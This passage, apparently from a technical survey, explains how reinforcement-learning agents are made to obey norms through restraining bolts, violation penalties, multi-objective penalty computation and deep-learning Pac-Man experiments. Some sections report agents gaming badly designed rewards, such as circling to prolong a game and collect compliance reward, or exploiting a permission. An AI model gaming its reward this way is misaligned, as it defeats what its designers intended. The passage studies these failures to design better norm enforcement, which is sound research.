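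A policy fix instead judges risk by the worst case. If p were 0.1%, the probability-weighted penalty would be 40, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot would leave the glass. A worst-case planner with the same weights would compare 40,000 with 200, and so it would vacuum. This caution does little harm when the only possible accident is a ghost two cells away. In traffic, where almost any manoeuvre could end in a collision, nearly every plan would have the same worst case, and the planner would have little basis for choosing between a careful driver's route and a reckless one's.

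## Restraining bolts: penalties triggered by automata

Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot needs the probability of every outcome in advance to weigh its violations. A restraining bolt also assigns numbers to temporal formulas, but an agent can learn under it by trial and error. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes the name from the *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient. Someone other than the agent's designer can attach the bolt to an agent that already has its own task.

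The bolt is a set of pairs (φ, r), where φ is a temporal formula about finite runs and r is a reward. At each step, the agent receives r on top of its ordinary reward if the run so far satisfies φ. This extra reward depends on the history, so it is not Markov, and Q-learning cannot handle it directly.

### Combining the automata with the decision process

Suppose a merchant's world has only two states, home and market. The merchant can stay or travel, and loses 1 point for each journey. The bolt contains the single pair (◇market, 10), so the merchant earns 10 points at every step once it has been to market. The automaton for ◇market has two states, "not yet" and "visited", and "visited" is accepting. Each state of the product combines a state of the automaton with a state of the world.

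| Product state | Action | Next product state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet, home | stay | not yet, home | 0 |
| not yet, home | travel | visited, market | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| visited, market | stay | visited, market | 10 |
| visited, market | travel | visited, home | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| visited, home | stay | visited, home | 10 |
| visited, home | travel | visited, market | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The automaton reads the merchant's new location after each action, so the combination "not yet, market" never occurs. Staying at home earns 0 points before the first trip and 10 points after it. In the product, being at home before the trip and being at home after it are different states, so the reward is Markov again.

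The same construction works for any number of formulas. A product state is (q₁, …, qₙ, s), with one automaton state for each formula. The probability of moving to (q₁′, …, qₙ′, s′) is P(s, a, s′) if every automaton moves from qᵢ to qᵢ′ when it reads the labels of s′, and 0 otherwise. The reward is R(s, a) plus rᵢ for each automaton that is now in an accepting state.

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi proved in 2018 that the product is equivalent to the original problem with its history-dependent reward. Every policy for one corresponds to a policy for the other with the same expected reward, so an optimal policy for the product gives an optimal policy for the original problem. In the example, the best policy is to travel in "not yet, home" and otherwise stay. This policy depends only on the current state of the product, although in the original world it means "go to market once, then stay there",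 which depends on the past. A Q-learning agent can train without building the whole product first, because it only needs the automata's current states as extra inputs.

De Giacomo and colleagues went further by letting the bolt observe things that the agent cannot. In one of their examples, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party can see where people are but not who they are. The bolt requires the robot to give everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. To check this, the bolt tracks identities, ages and deliveries. The robot receives only the automaton's state and the rewards from the bolt.

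The proof that the robot needs only its own state and the automaton's has a gap. It assumes that once these two states and the action are known, the bolt's current observations are irrelevant to what happens next. In the experiment, the guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seats must not get wine. If the guests changed seats between games, the robot couldn't work out from the two states where the child was sitting. The gap doesn't affect the later work on norms, because the labels there depend only on the agent's own state and action.

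In one test, an agent played the arcade game Breakout, bouncing a ball to knock out bricks, and the bolt required it to clear the columns from left to right. The agent observed only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt tracked which bricks were left. The same bolt worked for two agents, one of which could also shoot at the bricks. In another test, the party robot had two guests to serve and learned a satisfactory policy after about a minute of simulation. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training always found a policy that met the bolt's requirements. They do not guarantee that a trained agent will comply in general, since a bolt can require something impossible. They also leave open how large the bolt's rewards should be relative to the agent's own.

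### Why rewarding compliance backfires

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues found that using compliance specifications as the bolt's formulas causes problems with conditional norms. The specification □(q → p) is true as long as q has not occurred, so the agent collects the reward at every step where the norm does not apply, and it collects more the longer the run lasts. In their experiments, the agent went round in circles to prolong the game.

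One example uses a small map with one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. Extracting a resource earns 50 points, and delivering it to the market earns 100. A norm forbids extracting wood, so the bolt gives a reward of r at every step for □(tree → ¬extract). The merchant starts in the dangerous area and has three policies to consider. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Policy | Discounted points from the task | Discounted compliance reward |
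|---|---|---|
| Obey: take only the ore to market | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ = 75.4 | ten steps: 6.51r |
| Disobey: take the ore and the wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ = 143.0 | nine of ten steps: 5.86r |
| Delay: keep trying to escape from the bandits, which always fails | −50γ¹⁵ = −10.3 | fifteen steps: 7.94r |

The merchant can try to escape fifteen times before its injuries end the game, at a cost of 50 points. The designer wants obeying to have the highest total, which requires two things:

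1. Obeying must beat disobeying. The difference in compliance reward is rγ⁴ and the difference in points is 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, so r must be greater than 50 + 100γ⁶ = 103.14.
2. Obeying must beat delaying. The delay earns r for five more steps but loses the points from the task, so r must be less than (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) = 59.99.

No reward satisfies both conditions, because any reward large enough to keep the merchant away from the tree is also large enough to keep it among the bandits.

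However, the first condition assumes that a disobedient merchant loses r for only one step. Once the merchant has extracted wood, □(tree → ¬extract) is false of the whole run, so the original bolt would withhold r for all six remaining steps. The lower limit then drops to about 22.0, and any reward between 22.0 and 59.99 produces the intended behaviour. The problem returns if nothing ends the delay, because a merchant that could stay among the bandits forever would collect 10r. This lowers the upper limit to about 21.6, just below the lower one.

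Another solution is to reward compliance only at the end of the game. De Giacomo and colleagues allow for this with a label that marks the final state. Delay would then only postpone the reward, and in the example any final reward above about 175 would make obeying the best policy. But a merchant that had broken the norm once would already have lost the reward, so it would have no reason to obey for the rest of the game.

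### From rewards to sanctions

Neufeld and colleagues therefore switched from rewarding compliance to punishing violations. They took the idea from the American logician Alan Ross Anderson. In 1958 he proposed reducing deontic logic to alethic modal logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the logic of necessary truth and related notions. In his reduction, "p is obligatory" means that, necessarily, if p is false, a sanction follows.

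A single unspecified sanction is not enough for contrary-to-duty obligations, because a gentle murder and a brutal one would both incur it. The bolt avoids this by giving every norm its own sanction with its own size. A *normative restraining bolt* is a set of pairs (ψ, −r), where ψ is a violation specification and r is a positive number. Each kind of obligation has its own form of specification:

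| Obligation | Violation specification | Violated when |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: p whenever q | ◇(q ∧ ¬p) | q is true and p is false |
| Maintenance: after q, keep p true until deadline d | ◇(q ∧ (¬d until ¬p)) | p fails before the deadline has passed |
| Achievement: after q, make p true before deadline d | ◇(q ∧ (¬p until d)) | the deadline arrives and p has not been true |

At each step, the agent's reward is R(s, a) minus the penalties for all the norms it violates at that step. A norm that is not in force cannot be violated, so the agent gains nothing by waiting until it does not apply. Discounting still gives the agent some reason to delay an unavoidable violation, but the delay also reduces the present value of the goods the merchant is taking to market.

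The automata now read the agent's action as well as the labels of its state, so the violation of a duty to stop at a red light can be written as ◇(red ∧ ¬stop). Previously, when Neufeld and colleagues turned norms into formulas for a shield, they had to express "stop" as "driving now and not driving in the next state".

A strong permission becomes a reward that cancels a penalty. For the holiday cottage, the bolt would contain (◇fence, −5) for the ban and (◇(fence ∧ seaside), +5) for the exception. An owner with a fence by the sea receives both, for a total of zero, while an inland owner with a fence receives only the penalty. The two amounts must match. If someone raised the penalty to 8 but left the reward at 5, seaside owners would lose 3 points for something they are allowed to do. If someone instead lowered the penalty to 2, seaside owners would gain 3 points for putting up a fence.

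The automata also need a way to recover from a violation. Once ◇danger becomes true, it stays true, so the automaton would remain in its accepting state and the merchant would be penalized at every step until the game ended. Entering danger again would then add no further penalty. Neufeld and colleagues solve this by resetting the automaton. It returns to its initial state after the violation of a punctual or achievement obligation, but if a maintenance obligation is violated, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force.

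This usually closes the loophole in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, where a robot could talk through a whole phone call and incur only one suspension. Suppose the robot is silent when the phone rings and then talks for nine steps. The automaton returns to "pending" after each violation, so the robot receives nine penalties. But if the robot is already talking when the phone rings, the state just before the violation is "idle". The automaton returns to "idle" and no longer tracks the call, so the robot is penalized once and can talk for the rest of the call without further penalty. A designer could fix this by making the automaton go to "pending" whenever the trigger occurs and the deadline has not arrived.

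### The pacifist norms with two penalties

The bolt for the pacifist merchant contains one pair for the ban on dangerous areas and one for the duty to negotiate by unloading:

- (◇danger, −5)
- (◇(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), −120)

Their penalties for a single step add up as follows:

| The merchant | For being in danger | For not unloading | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out of danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
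| is attacked and unloads | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| is attacked and fights | 5 | 120 | 125 |

This is the ranking of the three outcomes under Hansson's semantics, which no single compliance specification could express. Any two positive penalties would produce the same order. The merchant is penalized for entering danger and again for fighting there, so it has a reason to obey each norm whether or not it has broken the other.

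The sizes of the penalties matter because they are on the same scale as the merchant's earnings. Suppose the merchant has to choose between a safe path and a more profitable one through danger. The table below uses invented values, ignores discounting and counts one step in danger.

| Route | Points | Penalties | Total | Total if the ore is worth 50 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
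| Danger, then unload | 150 | 5 | 145 | 145 |
| Danger, then fight | 300 | 125 | 175 | 225 |

The extra ore lies on the dangerous route before the bandits, so a merchant that unloads does not profit from it. At the ore's original price, the merchant takes the safe path. When the ore becomes more valuable, the best policy is to take the dangerous route and fight, which breaks both norms. A high enough gain will therefore always outweigh the penalties and make a violation the best policy.

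The ban on danger is especially weak in this bolt. A merchant with valuable goods has other reasons to avoid dangerous areas, since it will have to give up the goods or lose 120 points for fighting. If its bag is empty and it can still perform the unloading action, it has nothing to give up, so a gain of just over 5 points is enough to make it enter.

### Three merchants

Neufeld and colleagues tested three bolts on the merchant's map, training each agent for 5,000 practice games.

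| Norms | Penalties | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | 5 for danger, 120 for not unloading when attacked | unloads in the first dangerous area and avoids the second |
| Environmentally friendly: do not extract wood, except when carrying none | 100, cancelled by a reward of 100 | extracts wood exactly once |
| Early: having left home, reach the market before sunset | 50 | takes a shorter, less profitable route and arrives in time |

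The pacifist merchant behaved as it had under the theorem prover, but no prover had to run during training or play. Neufeld and colleagues say that without the resetting rule, the merchant would have entered the second dangerous area, since it would have been incurring the penalty either way. In the environmental case, extracting wood now also collects it, so the merchant can no longer exploit the permission by felling every tree and leaving the wood on the ground. The early merchant is the first of the Vienna group's agents to obey a norm with a deadline, a kind of norm that neither the supervisor nor the violation counts could represent.

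In the pacifist test, however, Neufeld and colleagues configured the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market. Otherwise it might have stayed around its home, the only way to comply with both norms. All three tests also used the same small map, on which escape always failed, and penalties found by trial and error. These tests show that a bolt can produce the right behaviour if someone finds suitable penalties, but not how hard it would be to find them for twenty norms, or how often the agent would break the norms in a less predictable world.

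### Computing the penalties

Robohub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* describes three problems with tuning the bolts by hand. It was unwieldy when norms conflicted, the agent had to be retrained when the norms changed, and nothing guaranteed that the best policy would minimise violations. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues used multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to calculate the penalties instead.

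They treat each norm as a separate objective. As in norm-guided reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum, but each norm now has its own Q-table:

Q(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + … + rₙQₙ(s, a)

The weights r₁ to rₙ are the penalties of the earlier bolt. If every state has an action that is optimal for all the norms at once, a single policy can minimise the discounted number of violations of every norm. Where norms conflict, the designer ranks them, and the agent should minimise their violations in lexicographic order, with the task as the lowest priority. An *ordered normative restraining bolt* consists of the violation specifications and this ranking, without numerical penalties.

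The remaining problem is to find penalties that reproduce the ranking. Here is an invented example with one norm and three policies:

| Policy | Expected violations | Points | Total with penalty 10 | Total with penalty 18 | Total with penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 1 | 75 | 65 | 57 | 45 |
| C | 2 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 40 |

Policy C has the highest total for any penalty below 20, and policy A has the highest for any penalty above 20. Policy B never has the highest total. The *convex hull*, the set of policies that are optimal for some choice of weights, therefore consists of A and C. A strict ranking requires A, so the penalty must be above 20.

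With several norms, the method has four steps:

1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration calculates the policies that are optimal for some set of positive penalties, together with their expected violations of each norm and their expected points.
2. The program picks the policy that comes first in the designer's ranking.
3. Linear programming finds the penalties with the smallest sum for which this policy beats every other policy in the hull by a small margin.
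4. The agent learns by Q-learning with these penalties.

Unlike B, the policy picked in step 2 can always be selected by some penalty, because large enough weights can always reproduce a strict ranking, as Neufeld and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning. The calculation also answers the objection that a large enough gain makes a violation worthwhile, at least for a given game, because it sets the penalties above every available gain. If ore becomes more valuable, someone has to recalculate the penalties.

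For the pacifist norms, the computed penalties are 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for not unloading. The earlier penalties of 5 and 120, found by trial and error, were a little under twice as large as necessary. The merchant behaved as before, and the game again forced it to move towards the market.

In a harder case, the merchant's highest priority is to reach the market before sunset and its second is to stay out of danger, but the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. With only the ban on danger, the merchant circled near its home until the game timed out. When the sunset norm was added, it went through the first dangerous area, avoided the second even though more resources lay that way, and arrived before sunset.

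The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for danger, so the more important norm has the smaller penalty. This is because a penalty doesn't measure a norm's moral importance and only has to outweigh the temptation to break it. The merchant also earns points for delivering goods to the market, which presumably gives it most of its incentive to go there. The penalty for danger has to outweigh the value of the resources beyond the second group of bandits.

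Because the definition compares *discounted* numbers of violations, it has an awkward consequence. Strictly speaking, the merchant should wait near its home for as long as it can still reach the market before sunset, regardless of the points it loses, because waiting postpones its first step into danger.

In the last case, the norms change during the game. The merchant is forbidden to extract wood, but from step 15 on it may do so if it is carrying none. The computed penalty is 88.1, and the permission cancels it with a reward of the same size. The merchant left the first tree alone, extracted wood from another after step 15, and then obeyed the ban again. Because each norm has its own table, the program can switch a norm off without further training by setting its weight to zero. But the remaining tables contain estimates of what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as trained, so the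 resulting policy may not be the best under the new norms.

The main drawback is the amount of computation needed to find the hull. The hull can contain as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, and every norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. In a world with ten states and four actions, the limit is 4¹⁰, or about a million policies. Adding one norm with a three-state automaton raises it to 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The real numbers are much smaller, because many combinations of states never occur and most policies are not optimal for any weights.

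Even so, calculating the two penalties for the conflict between sunset and danger took about two and a half hours and, according to the 2025 paper, less than 256 GB of memory. The 2026 paper gives the figure as up to 256 GB for two norms. The number of norms cannot be the only reason the calculation needs so much time and memory, since the pacifist bolt also has two norms and Neufeld and colleagues call its calculation fairly trivial. Value iteration also requires the transition probabilities, so this step gives up the main advantage restraining bolts had over Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner.

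The hull is one of several ways to get a strict ranking. The algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* learn with one directly, without converting it into weights. Another way is to search for penalties by trying different values and observing how the trained agent behaves. Neufeld and colleagues did this for the merchant in 2026 and found different penalties but the same policy.

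## Pac-Man with conflicting norms and deep reinforcement learning

In environments where penalties cannot be calculated, the only practical option is to search for them. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues did this in Pac-Man, attaching normative restraining bolts to agents that learn with neural networks. Some of the norms they chose cannot all be obeyed in a game that Pac-Man wins.

### Where tables fail

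The maze has 5 by 18 cells, 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. Each food pellet is either present or eaten, so there are up to 2⁵⁵ arrangements of food pellets, about 36 million billion, not counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. A Q-table has a separate entry for every state the agent meets, so what the agent learns about one state doesn't carry over to similar ones.

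Norms make this worse, because each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. With three states per automaton, ten norms multiply it by up to 59,049.

A neural network calculates its estimates from a list of inputs, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. Each state of an automaton adds one input to this list. The input is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. If the automaton for a duty has the states "idle", "pending" and "violated", a pending duty appears as 0, 1, 0, and ten such norms add only 30 inputs.

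In most of the tests, the network's other inputs were 83 numbers describing the game, such as the score and the positions of the ghosts and the nearest food. In the rest, they were pictures of the maze. Neufeld and colleagues converted each picture to greyscale, shrank it to a third of its height and width, and combined two consecutive pictures to show movement. Three layers of the network extracted features from the pictures, and further layers combined these features with the automaton inputs.

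The Pac-Man agents learned with two algorithms, a deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DQN replaces the Q-table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action. It learns from random samples of stored past moves, correcting its estimates much as Q-learning does. PPO trains a network to give the probability of choosing each action, and raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. It limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, which keeps training stable.

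### Six norm bases

The norm bases combine four norms:

- **Vegan:** Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- **Blue permission:** Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost.
- **Hungry:** from the start of the game, Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- **Penalty:** after eating a ghost, Pac-Man must give up a turn by stopping.

"Hungry" is an achievement obligation whose deadline is a score instead of a time. "Penalty" is a contrary-to-duty obligation wherever the vegan norm applies.

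| Norm base | Vegan | Blue permission | Hungry | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | yes | | | |
| Vegetarian | yes | yes | | |
| Hungry | | | yes | |
| Hungry vegan | yes | | yes | |
| Hungry vegetarian | yes | yes | yes | |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | yes | | yes | yes |

A hungry vegan Pac-Man is banned from eating ghosts but has a duty to eat one before reaching 100 points. Eating twelve pellets in twelve moves already takes the score past 100, so any normal winning game violates either the ban or the duty. Pac-Man could comply with both only by never reaching 100 points. The designers ranked the duty higher, so Pac-Man should eat one ghost early and spare the others. A hungry vegetarian Pac-Man can avoid the conflict by eating the blue ghost.

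### The car in the garage

The 2025 method would have turned this ranking into penalties that enforce it strictly. Calculating those penalties is infeasible for a game of this size, but Neufeld and colleagues also object to strict rankings in general. Their example is a self-driving car that never leaves the garage. The risk of a collision might be zero in the garage and one in a million on the road, and under a strict ranking no benefit of the journey can make up for the extra risk.

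The problem would remain if the car had to drive. Suppose one route has a collision risk of 10 in a million and another has 11 in a million, but the car must break several minor traffic rules to take the first. The strict ranking still places the first route higher. When outcomes depend on chance, two policies rarely have exactly the same risk, so the lower-ranked norms and the task almost never affect the choice.

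The argument is convincing against a ranking with no tolerance, but less so against lexicographic methods in general, since the one Schiehl used for his Pac-Man agents treats nearly equal values as ties. With a tolerance of two in a million, the car would leave the garage and take the second route, though someone would have to choose the tolerance.

### A softer ranking

Neufeld and colleagues propose instead to look for an *approximately ideal policy*, one that maximizes a score the user has defined. The user can choose any formula that can be calculated from sample games. Theirs is:

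policy score = (average game score ÷ highest possible game score) + Σ bʷ × compliance

The sum is over the norms, and w is each norm's rank, with 1 the least important. Two norms may share a rank. Compliance is 1 minus the ratio of the average number of violations to the largest possible number, so it is 1 if Pac-Man never violates the norm and 0 if it violates the norm at every opportunity.

The number b determines how strict the ranking is. Sherali and Soyster proved in 1983 that a weighted sum of this kind reproduces a strict ranking if b is large enough. With a smaller b, a large gain on a minor norm can outweigh a small loss on a major one. At b = 1, every norm counts as much as the game score.

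Two of the hungry vegetarian agents from the experiments show the difference. "Hungry" has rank 2 and can be violated at most once per game. "Vegetarian", the ban as limited by the permission, has rank 1 and can be violated at most twice, because there are two power pellets and Pac-Man can eat the orange ghost once after each. The highest possible game score is 1,795.

| | PPO agent | DQN agent |
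|---|---|---|
| "Hungry" violations per game | 0.0483 | 0.0776 |
| Orange ghosts eaten per game | 0.3998 | 0.0520 |
| Average game score | 1,194 | 1,182 |
| Policy score at b = 2 | 0.665 + 2 × 0.8001 + 4 × 0.9517 = 6.07 | 0.659 + 2 × 0.9740 + 4 × 0.9224 = **6.30** |
| Policy score at b = 10 | 0.665 + 10 × 0.8001 + 100 × 0.9517 = **103.84** | 0.659 + 10 × 0.9740 + 100 × 0.9224 = 102.64 |

In 100 games, the DQN agent breaks the more important norm about eight times and the PPO agent about five times, but the DQN agent eats about 35 fewer orange ghosts. The DQN agent therefore ranks higher at b = 2 and lower at b = 10, and the order changes at about b = 5.9.

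The value of b determines how many orange ghosts count as much as one "hungry" violation. One "hungry" violation lowers the policy score by b², and one orange ghost lowers it by b/2, so a "hungry" violation counts as much as 2b orange ghosts, which is 4 at b = 2 and 20 at b = 10.

The factor of 2 comes from the largest possible number of orange ghosts, which depends on the maze. If the maze had four power pellets, a "hungry" violation would count as much as 40 orange ghosts at b = 10, even though the norms and their ranking were the same. Many real norms, such as a ban on changing lanes without signalling, have no obvious maximum number of violations, so the designer would have to invent one.

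### A hundred trials per norm base

The search for penalties treats them like any other setting of a learning program:

1. An optimization program proposes a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm, guided by the results of earlier trials.
2. The agent trains from scratch five times with these penalties.
3. Each of the five policies plays 1,000 games, and their averages give a policy score with b = 10.
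4. After 100 trials, the penalties with the highest policy score win.

Before the search, Neufeld and colleagues set penalties by hand to find out how much training each norm base needs. The amount ranged from 2.5 million moves for the vegan norm with DQN to 20 million for the hungry vegan with PPO. Training one policy for 20 million moves takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a search with 500 such policies takes about 2,500 core-hours, though many can run at once.

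For the vegan norm base, the search yielded a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points a ghost is worth. As the penalty rose, violations and game scores both fell and then levelled off. Penalties for two conflicting norms are harder to tune. Raising the vegan penalty too far led to more "hungry" violations, and large penalties for either norm lowered the game score.

The policy score and the reward under a restraining bolt are both weighted sums of points and violations, so we could take the penalties for a perfect learner directly from the formula, without a search. For the hungry vegetarian at b = 10, multiplying the weights by 1,795 gives penalties of 8,975 points for an orange ghost and 179,500 for a "hungry" violation. Ignoring discounting, an agent that learned perfectly under these penalties would reach the highest possible policy score.

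Both numbers lie far outside the range the program searched, and penalties much larger than every other reward tend to make learning unstable. The search is useful because it finds penalties with which an imperfect learner behaves well, so penalties that suit PPO may not suit DQN.

### Results for each norm base

For the final results, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies with the chosen penalties, because reporting the best trial would have overstated performance. Each policy played 10,000 games, so each row below is an average over 200,000 games. The column for forbidden ghosts counts both colours under the vegan norm and only orange ghosts under the vegetarian one.

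| Norm base | Algorithm | Games won | Average score | "Hungry" violations per game | Forbidden ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | 93.1% | 869 | – | 0.009 |
| Vegan | PPO | 89.2% | 839 | – | 0.005 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 89.9% | 1,214 | – | 0.053 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 87.7% | 963 | – | 0.024 |
| Hungry | DQN | 82.4% | 1,438 | 0.121 | – |
| Hungry | PPO | 83.2% | 1,441 | 0.056 | – |
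| Hungry vegan | DQN | 18.1% | 44 | 0.406 | 0.093 |
| Hungry vegan | PPO | 81.7% | 909 | 0.036 | 1.032 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN | 89.4% | 1,223 | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 86.4% | 1,194 | 0.048 | 0.400 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | DQN | 77.4% | 856 | 0.119 | 0.860 |
| Hungry vegan with penalty | PPO | 90.0% | 1,030 | 0.033 | 1.099 |

Agents trained without norms won about 85% of their games, averaged about 1,495 points and ate about 3.7 of the four ghosts they could eat. In 65% (DQN) and 73% (PPO) of games, they reached 100 points without eating a ghost.

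The simple ban worked very well. The vegetarian PPO agent was too cautious, eating on average only 0.73 of the two blue ghosts it was allowed to eat, while the DQN agent ate 1.90. This violates no norms, but it accounts for most of the 250-point gap between the two agents. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the 83 features made it hard for PPO to distinguish the ghosts.

PPO handled the conflict between "hungry" and "vegan" almost as the designers intended. It failed to eat a ghost in time in fewer than 4% of games and ate more than one in only 5.6%. After breaking the ban once, Pac-Man usually obeyed it for the remaining ghosts, although each was worth 200 points. With a formula that only separates compliant runs from non-compliant ones, an agent has no reason to keep obeying a ban it has already broken.

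DQN failed on the same norm base. It won only 18% of its games and broke the higher-priority norm in about 41%. It ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game, so it ate a ghost in at most about 9% of games. In the other half of its games, it neither ate a ghost nor violated the duty to eat one, so its score cannot have reached 100. An agent can comply with both norms only by playing badly. Some games probably ended at a time limit, because the average score of 44 is too high for a ghost to have caught Pac-Man in every game DQN did not win.

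The penalties may partly explain the failure, because the search for this norm base had used PPO. DQN had also done much worse than PPO with the penalties set by hand. Yet on the hungry vegan norm base with the extra penalty norm, where the search again used PPO, DQN won 77% of its games and broke the "hungry" norm in only 12%, so the conflict alone does not explain the failure.

Adding the blue permission should remove the conflict, and DQN's win rate did recover to 89%, but agents trained with either algorithm still ate many orange ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues also tried an alternative set of penalties, which produced the DQN agent in the worked example. With these, DQN had fewer than half as many "hungry" violations and ate a quarter as many orange ghosts as with the penalties in the table, and it scored only 41 points less. Five policies per trial may be too few to tell whether the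 improvement came from better penalties or from chance in training.

Violations of the contrary-to-duty norm almost disappeared. Agents trained without norms failed to stop after about 93% of the ghosts they ate, or about 3.4 times per game. With the norm, PPO failed 0.0032 times per game, or after about 0.3% of the ghosts it ate, and DQN never failed. The paper reports 0.08% for PPO because it divides by all possible violations, including those for ghosts that Pac-Man never ate. However, the norm is easy to follow, since stopping for a turn loses Pac-Man one point and carries some risk, whereas the merchant had to give up all its goods.

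### Learning from pictures

With pictures as input, Neufeld and colleagues report results only for DQN and three of the norm bases.

| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 88.1% | 837 | 0.0009 |
| Vegetarian | 89.8% | 1,176 | 0.1005 |
| Hungry | 65.2% | 1,260 | 0.1386 |
| Hungry, best trial | 85.8% | 1,500 | 0.0740 |

The vegan agent ate a tenth as many ghosts as the DQN agent that received the 83 features. The vegetarian agent did worse than its counterpart because scared ghosts turn a very pale orange or blue, and the conversion to grey probably made them harder to distinguish.

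Training on the other three norm bases, all of which combine "hungry" with the ban, produced no policies that played well. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes only when the score reaches 100, so the network has to connect it with a chance to eat one many moves earlier. The ban, meanwhile, discourages eating ghosts with an immediate penalty.

Besides the pictures, the network received the states of the automata, which still read exact labels supplied by the game. A robot would have to recognize from its camera images that a norm has been triggered or violated. Neufeld and colleagues warn that recognition mistakes would lead to undeserved or missing punishments, which could slow learning and worsen the resulting policy.

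### Comparing systems across mazes

All the Pac-Man studies use the same scoring rules, but not the same maze. A Pac-Man that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370 points in the supervisor's larger maze and 995 in the small maze of 2026. The last column below divides the average score by the limit for the maze used. The small-maze figures for policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL come from the OFTEN-DEEPRL study, as reported in the 2026 paper.

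| System under the vegan norm | Maze | Ghosts per game | Average score | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | small | 0.009 | 869 | 87% |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | small | 0.005 | 839 | 84% |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | small | 0.06 | 825 | 83% |
| Policy fixes | small | 0.19 | 793 | 80% |
| Policy fixes, six steps | large | 0.02 | 1,257 | 92% |
| Normative supervisor | large | 0.043 | 1,210 | 88% |
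| Ghost-avoiding policy of 2018 | large | 0.03 | 1,269 | 93% |

The restraining bolts prevented more violations than any other system, even though they were tested in the small maze, where ghosts are harder to avoid. For policy fixes, Adam and Eiter reported about 0.02 ghosts eaten per game in the larger maze, roughly a tenth of the 0.19 in the small one. Comparing that 0.19 with the supervisor's 0.043 would therefore be unfair to policy fixes.

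The vegetarian results are closer. OFTEN-DEEPRL ate 0.03 forbidden ghosts per game and averaged 1,139 points. The DQN agent scored more but ate 0.053, and the PPO agent ate slightly fewer, 0.024, but scored 176 points less, so neither was better on both counts. (The vegetarian rows for the supervisor are not directly comparable, because there the blue ghost was the forbidden one.)

For the bolt, the designer only has to supply violation specifications and the labels they mention, while the two planning systems need a written model of how the game works. The bolt needs far more training, though. Its vegan DQN agent trained for 2.5 million moves, compared with 250 games for the supervisor's agent. The comparison covers only the two simplest norm bases because nobody has modelled the others for the planning systems.

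### Measured rates in place of proofs

The 2025 method of computing penalties came with what Neufeld and colleagues call formal guarantees on minimizing norm violations. If the environment is known, the best policy under those penalties also respects the ranking. The deep-learning version lacks this guarantee because the search may miss suitable penalties and the network may not learn the best policy for the penalties it gets. The evidence for compliance is therefore the number of violations in test games.

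The rate is precise as an average over so many games, but it describes 20 policies, and a user would deploy only one. Even if all 20 training runs succeed, the true failure rate of training runs could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testing the particular policy before using it can reduce this risk. Tests would still not show how it behaves in conditions they left out, such as ghosts that chase Pac-Man instead of wandering. A proof would have the same limit if its model of the game left those conditions out, but the model would at least be explicit.

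A violation rate also doesn't show why the violations occurred. The supervisor's violation reports at least showed that Pac-Man had usually been trapped. The vegan DQN agent ate about 89 ghosts per 10,000 games, but this count doesn't separate the ghosts it could not avoid from those it ate for points.

Changing the norms also means retraining the agent. The 2025 agent had a separate table for each norm, so a program could switch one off. Here the network learns from a single combined reward, because the standard software for deep reinforcement learning does not support several objectives. The original bolts had the same drawback, according to AIhub's article on the 2025 method.

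### Who chooses b

Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10 for the search and then examined other values for the hungry vegetarian. They needed no new training, because they could recalculate every trial's policy score for any b. The winning trial changes when b is about 6.9, 11.5 and 61, so b = 5 or b = 15 would have led to different penalties than b = 10. As b rises, Pac-Man breaks the "hungry" norm slightly less often, eats many more orange ghosts and earns more points.

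They conclude that a lower b gives a better overall result. Most people would probably agree, given how little compliance with the "hungry" norm falls. But this judgement depends on how much one norm matters compared with the other, which neither the norms nor their ranking specify. If "hungry" stood for a duty to rescue someone and "vegetarian" for a parking rule, the same figures would support a high b.

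The Pac-Man experiments have included an adjustable trade-off from the start. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that in the study by Noothigattu and colleagues, one number set the balance between two policies and so determined whether Pac-Man spared the ghosts or collected more points. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues asked whether engineers have the right to decide which ethics a machine should follow. Their 2026 experiments let the "user" define the policy score. For a car, the user could be the owner, the manufacturer or a regulator.

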